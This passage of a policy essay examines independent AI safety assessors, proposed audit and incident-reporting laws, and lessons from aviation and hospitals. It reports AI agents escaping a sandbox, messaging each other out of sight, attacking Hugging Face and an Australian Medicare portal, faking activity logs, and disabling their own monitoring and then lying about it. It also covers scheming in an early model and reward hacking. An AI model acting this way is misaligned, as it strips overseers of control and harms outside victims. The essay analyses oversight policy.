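Gyges's evidence about independence comes partly from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. METR refuses cash from the developers but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a great deal. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme supported by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits there is no proof that the grantmaker intended the money for METR.

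These ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor. Still, METR's published findings have not been noticeably gentle. It has reported that one of Anthropic's arguments was inadequate, that another could not rule out misalignment, and that a model might have crossed a threshold without the company saying so. An assessor captured by the company would be unlikely to publish all three findings. But readers cannot see which questions METR chose not to ask, and friendship may influence that choice more than the wording of a report.

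Apollo, by contrast, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses any payment that depends on the result and any grant or investment from a developer outside the evaluation contract. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer away from that developer's evaluation.

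This removes the most obvious financial incentive to please the client, but assessors can still hope for another contract, and that hope was enough to corrupt pollution audits in Gujarat. METR relies on donors instead of clients, but some of those donors have interests of their own. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly, but that neither exists yet. Paying and assigning assessors centrally, as the Gujarat experiment did, would give Apollo and METR less reason to worry about displeasing clients or donors.

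Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait for a period before taking a job at a company they have audited. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as a US regulator already does for the auditors of listed companies. These rules would address conflicts of interest that assessors now have to manage by themselves.

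### Checking claims or producing evidence

Even a fully independent assessor needs something to check, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including one that models have not attempted to undermine human control during internal use. A single record of a model deliberately switching off its monitoring in ordinary use would be strong evidence against that claim.

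In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that this is the right place to start. Cotra argues that most of what developers say about losing control of AI is too general and imprecise to verify. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may teach a model to do well on existing tests. Cotra wants assessors to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much evidence as possible.

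She gives three reasons for publication. Competitors could copy safety methods that work, which are hard to share privately for legal reasons. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a disaster but do not profit from speed, could help decide how much caution is reasonable. Readers could judge the assessors, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

The two approaches suit different parts of the recorder problem. An assessor can verify whether the developer ran its promised tests and who saw the results. Determining whether the behaviour is a minor fault or an early sign of something worse requires new experiments, because written claims cannot settle it. Cotra's approach also conflicts more with commercial secrecy, as the redactions in METR's November assessment show.

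### What the law requires

American lawmakers have repeatedly proposed compulsory audits and then removed them. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially followed its safety protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to check. The legislature removed this requirement before passing the law. Developers must still describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how far the assessors were involved before a release, but they can comply even if the assessors were hardly involved.

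New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. An early version of the bill required a yearly outside audit, but the amended law does not. Some law firms still listed the requirement in notes written in early 2026.

Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Like the dropped California provision, the requirement focuses on whether a developer follows its own safety framework. To judge that properly, an auditor would need internal test results and decision records as well as the published documents.

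A yearly audit would come too late to decide most releases. If a release is equally likely to fall at any point in the year, the next audit is six months away on average, well after the two-month delay would have ended. The audit could still influence the decision, because executives would know that an auditor would read the test results. That influence is strongest if the auditor's findings reach people who can penalise the company, such as regulators, customers or the board.

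Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Signatories whose models pose the most serious risks agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for developers that searched early for qualified evaluators but could not find any. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help increase the supply.

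The European code provides for tests of a model, whereas the Illinois law covers the company's conduct. An external tester under the code might discover the recorder problem without learning what the executives did about it. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale, a power the embedded assessors lack.

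Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge. Anthropic says the accord commits companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep that promise with a narrow, brief assessment. OpenAI presented its four pilots as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

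California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have rewarded certified AI developers with some protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused. Private organisations approved by the state would have certified the developers. The bill stalled in the legislature.

Protection from lawsuits can weaken the incentive that an audit is meant to strengthen. A developer that bears 70% of the harm would profit from the two-month delay. If certification reduced its share to 50%, the delay would cost the developer $100 million more than it saved, and a profit-minded board would release the model without the delay. The bill's approach would have worked only if the certifiers insisted on repairs that the company no longer had a financial reason to make.

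### Whether audits reward weak promises

An audit against a company's own framework can make a company with strict commitments look worse than one with vague commitments. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that disables its monitoring, while another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both find that their model disables its monitoring and release it on schedule anyway, the first fails its audit and the second passes.

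If this kind of problem appears before one release in five, the strict promise costs its developer an average of $120 million per release (a fifth of $600 million), while the vague promise costs nothing. Customers who see only that both companies passed their audits will pay them the same, so over time the company with the strict promise has a reason to weaken its framework.

Developers were already under this pressure before any state required an audit. OpenAI left its strictest commitment out of the framework it wrote for SB 53, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's August risk report also lists changes to its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold can be sensible when the old one measured the wrong thing, but an auditor who checks only compliance would have no reason to ask whether that was why the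 developer changed it.

But without audits, a strict promise may be worth even less, because customers cannot tell whether the company keeps it. The difficulty comes from reducing the audit to a pass or fail.

Several changes could prevent a developer from passing an audit merely by promising little. The law could set minimum commitments that every framework must contain. Auditors could report which promises were too vague to test, as the dropped California provision would have required. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare a company's practices with industry best practice as well as with its own policies. Auditors would then have to make harder judgements and would sometimes disagree, but a careful company would get credit for safety costs that a careless one had avoided.

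### Whether an assessment has changed a costly decision

Outside assessments have changed what developers know. In summer 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and reported three. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

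Having to prepare those transcripts for METR exposed a gap in the company's own work before METR had analysed them. The wider search must have taken staff time and computing power, but it did not delay a product.

METR has also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026, and another did the same at OpenAI later in the year with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The testers found vulnerabilities in both systems that the companies had not known about. Fixing a monitoring system costs money, but probably little compared with losing two months of sales.

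The clearest public advice to hold back a model dates from May 2025. In its published safety assessment of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo had tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version, in which it believed the problem was largely fixed. Anthropic had found related faults itself and might have fixed them without Apollo's advice, and it did not say that the advice had delayed the release.

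The largest known sacrifices AI developers have made for safety were reactions to what their own models had done. OpenAI paused some training before METR published its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Cotra notes that Anthropic also reported slowing its reinforcement learning after the recent incidents. No developer has disclosed that an outside assessment made it delay a release or stop training when its executives would otherwise have gone ahead.

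Such a case might stay hidden, because a company would have little reason to announce that it had needed an assessor's advice. But the way developers have set up these assessments also makes them less likely to change a decision. Apollo warned before its pilot began that embedded evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on decisions. GovAI recommends clear rules for escalating a serious finding.

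OpenAI could fairly easily connect its Safety and Security Committee with its outside assessors, Apollo and METR. The committee can halt a release but has no publicly known staff, while the assessors have staff who know what to look for but no known power to halt a release. If the assessors could take an alarming result straight to the committee, its directors could act before the release, and the engineers who wanted two more months would not have to persuade the executives first.

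## Incident reporting in aviation, medicine and AI

Outside assessors learn only about the companies that let them in, but all developers and the authorities could learn from incident reports what has gone wrong at every developer. These reports could affect the two-month delay by giving directors better evidence of the danger or by making the company pay for more of the harm.

Better evidence helps a board that cares about outsiders but doubts that the repair is worth $600 million. Reports of near misses at three other developers might convince its directors that the engineers are right about the danger. They would not sway a board that considers only profit and expects the company to bear 20% of the harm. That board would delay only if it expected victims, customers and courts to learn enough about an accident to raise the company's share of the harm above 60%.

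Candid reporting and accountability call for opposite rules. People describe their mistakes most freely when nobody will punish them or publish their names, but victims and customers can hold a company responsible only if they find out what it did.

### How American aviation collects near misses

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

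The FAA set up a national reporting programme the following year, but pilots had reason to distrust it because the FAA can also fine them and suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that this enforcement role would discourage people from using the system, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. It therefore asked the space agency NASA, which has no such power, to receive the reports.

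NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days and may telephone the sender with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the sender's name, destroys the original, and adds many of the reports to a public database without identifying details. If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

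The FAA will not fine a pilot who has broken a rule unintentionally, or suspend the pilot's licence, if the returned slip proves that the pilot reported the event within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or mistakes that reveal incompetence, or anyone whom the FAA has found to have broken its rules in the previous five years. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) also forbids the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes.

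Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers sent NASA 106,087 reports in 2023, and more than two million between 1976 and the end of that year. These numbers do not measure how dangerous flying is. Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, while airline travel became much safer. They fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions against statistical claims based only on how often a problem is reported. Judged by report counts alone, an airline that encourages its pilots to report would look worse than one that discourages them.

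The system is good evidence that protecting people leads them to report, but weaker evidence that their reports change expensive decisions. NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports, and it cannot order anyone to act on them. In NASA's examples of success, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread, and the FAA agreed to correct a mistake on a navigation chart. Both changes were worthwhile, but neither required anyone to give up close to $600 million.

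Aviation also avoids much of the conflict between learning and accountability by handling accidents separately from near misses. Pilots report near misses in confidence, while the NTSB investigates accidents and publishes its findings, including who knew about the danger.

### What hospital staff do not report

Confidentiality helps little if people do not recognise an incident. In January 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*. Reviewers had examined the medical records of a sample of Medicare patients, most of them over 65, and identified those harmed by their care. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained these cases.

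One review found that hospital incident reporting systems had captured about 14% of harmful events. Hospital administrators said that staff would not have considered about six in ten of the missed events reportable. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Disagreement among staff about what counted as harm was a larger problem than fear of punishment, which may also have contributed. A follow-up in 2025 found that hospitals still missed about half of harmful events.

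Reporting an event did not guarantee that the hospital would fix the problem either. Of 40 reported events that the inspector general followed up, hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy after five.

The inspector general could estimate how much harm the incident reports had missed only because the medical records existed independently of them. AI developers have a similar record in their agents' transcripts. When Anthropic prepared transcripts for METR, it found a break-in that its own search had missed, much as the reviewers found harm that hospital staff had not reported. But an AI agent may falsify the records of its own actions.

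### What AI laws require developers to report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. The details below come from Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The European Union's rules are in its AI Act.

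| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and dangerous deception of the developer | The same | The same | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, vital infrastructure or fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the financial regulator | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
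| Anonymised yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | From January 2029 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff who manage the risk of these incidents | None in this law | Staff who manage the risk of these incidents | Workers who report breaches of the AI Act |
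| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The three states also require a developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of vital infrastructure, to five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, to 15 days for some other harms.

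The state laws leave out most near misses. If thieves copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury. San Francisco Public Press reports that California lawmakers weakened a duty to report hacking before they passed the law. Developers must report property damage only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage.

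The rule on deception applies even if no one is injured, but only if the model deceives its own developer. If the recorder flaw caused a near miss at a customer's hospital, the model would have deceived the hospital, not the developer, so the developer would probably not have to report it.

All three states also exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Officials can share a report with other government bodies, but a hospital choosing between two AI models cannot read it. The reports do little to help customers and victims hold a company responsible. In aviation, near-miss reports are confidential and accident investigations are public, whereas these states keep even reports of deaths confidential and do not ask for reports of most near misses.

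The yearly summaries may not make up for this. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If California described an incident in enough detail for engineers to learn from it, readers could often guess which company was involved.

The American fines are also small. If reporting an incident would cost a developer $100 million in lost sales, a $1 million fine would not by itself be enough reason to report it. In the EU, a developer with $50 billion of turnover could face a fine of $1.5 billion.

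### Reports and penalties so far

California runs a confidential online portal through which developers and members of the public can report incidents, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. There is no known public count of the reports developers have filed. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any developer was complying with the law, according to the news site Mission Local.

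No penalty under California's law is publicly known either. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a programming model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

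### Warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented incident so far. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking anything (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Many copies of the models worked as separate agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The sequence of events below combines accounts from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Not For Private Gain.

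| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents begin leaving each other messages on an internal system |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to the agents but let the evaluation continue |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, and OpenAI's repair erases their messages |
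| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, most intensely in the last three days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having stopped the attack itself, announces it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 and 20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this |

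About 1,200 agents found the messages and about 700 joined the attack. They ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It said this in hindsight, but the June alarm was not the only warning, because its staff had seen agents reach the internet more than a month before the attack.

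A shorter reporting deadline would not have been enough, because the clock in both California and New York starts only when a developer has reason to think that an incident as the law defines it has happened. The staff who investigated the 27 June alarm did not think it serious enough to stop the test, much like the hospital staff who did not realise that they had seen something reportable. If the alarm had started the clock, California's 15 days would have ended on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, and New York's 72 hours on 30 June, eight days before the attack began. A rule that named a specific event, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, would have applied before anyone understood what the agents were doing.

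### Whether any law required OpenAI to report it

Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Whether the exclusion applies is debatable, because it covers deception in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' skill at hacking. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law might therefore have required a report if the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, but no court has decided what that phrase means.

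New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force. Under the EU's AI Act, the duty to report begins once a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says an internal research model did most of the hacking. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European duty therefore could fail to cover the attack. But OpenAI has released the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, so European officials might still argue that the duty applied.

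The public therefore learned about the attack first from the victim, Hugging Face, and then from OpenAI. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, and Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI to explain its side. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published an investigation the same day, but OpenAI had limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They had also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. The NTSB would not accept such limits when investigating an air accident. Because of these limits, outsiders still depend on OpenAI to explain why staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

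The disclosures changed what developers did. Anthropic and Meta soon announced that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems, though ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) notes that those models already had internet access, sometimes by mistake. In August OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training. OpenAI's technical report also disclosed that the company had sometimes rewarded agents during training for exploiting flaws in their environment when their proper tools failed, which could have taught them to do it again. Other developers could then look for the same fault in their own training, but they received this warning three months after OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet.

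### The Medicare breach and OpenAI's other cases

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government began planning stricter rules for AI.

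Laws on data breaches generally require the organisation that held the data to notify the people affected. That approach worked reasonably well for Hugging Face, which detected the intruder within days, but it fails when the organisation doesn't notice the breach. California's law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, since nobody was injured. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June and had been required to tell the victim, the government could have found out up to three months earlier. But if OpenAI only discovered it in September, better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter deadline.

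OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That count is as poor a measure of OpenAI's relative safety as NASA's totals are of the safety of flying, because a company that publishes nothing has a count of zero. The list may also have been incomplete at first. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed at the time.

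Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October closely resemble the model that switches off its recorder. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. California's law would have required a report only if the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI published the cases anyway, which gave engineers elsewhere a precedent to cite when executives dismiss a similar test result. No developer is known to have delayed a release because of the cases.

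### Whether reporting punishes the candid

Companies that disclose incidents can be worse off than those that keep quiet. After OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, 15 states told it to preserve its documents and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. KQED noted that Google DeepMind, xAI and others had revealed no similar escapes, which does not mean that none had happened. Union coal mines could likewise look less safe than other mines because they reported more total injuries, even though they had fewer deaths.

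The Hugging Face case is a poor test of this objection because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and told the police, so it would have been risky for OpenAI to keep quiet. The objection applies better to incidents that outsiders would probably never have discovered, such as when agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring.

A legislature could protect developers that report, as the FAA protects those who report to it, by promising not to fine them for near misses they report promptly. The promise could exclude accidents, crimes and repeated failures. However, the aviation rule mainly protects individuals, and pilots usually endanger themselves when they make a mistake, whereas an AI developer's mistakes mostly endanger other people. If the protection also blocked victims' lawsuits, the developer would bear less of the harm and have less reason to pay for repairs.

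Another response is to give every developer the same legal duty to report incidents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for this on 3 August. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, although it had opposed the state's first AI safety bill and had not supported SB 53 until after the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but not the recorder problem, which involves only the developer's own security.

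Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objects that stricter duties would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes him on the cost of the extra staff, technology and committees, but also reports his view that the safeguards may be necessary. OpenAI had warned California's governor a year earlier that start-ups often cannot absorb such costs. The objection is stronger against compulsory monitoring, which requires a lot of computing power, than against reporting, which mainly requires a short description of what happened. In Illinois, every frontier developer will have to report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined for failing to.

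Reporting duties shared by all developers also work only if officials can tell when a developer has failed to report, so they depend partly on reports from other people. Hugging Face, Reuters and the Midas Project all revealed problems without OpenAI's permission. But outsiders can usually see only the damage. Hugging Face knew that something had attacked it, while OpenAI had the records that explained why. California's officials must review developers' reports but are allowed to ignore reports from the public.

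Employees can see both the cause of an incident and the company's response. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Evidence from American states that restricted retaliatory firing suggests that such protection can reduce injuries. But the two states' rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. CalMatters (2025) describes the California rule in similar terms. An engineer on a product team who saw the model switch off its recorder might not qualify, nor might a safety engineer who found the behaviour worrying but could not call the danger substantial.

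Illinois will also require large developers to let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the developer must update the employee every month and share the concerns with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone the employee has accused. This gives an engineer a way to reach the board without going through the executives who want to release the model. But if the release is three weeks away, the directors could easily receive the quarterly report after the model is out.
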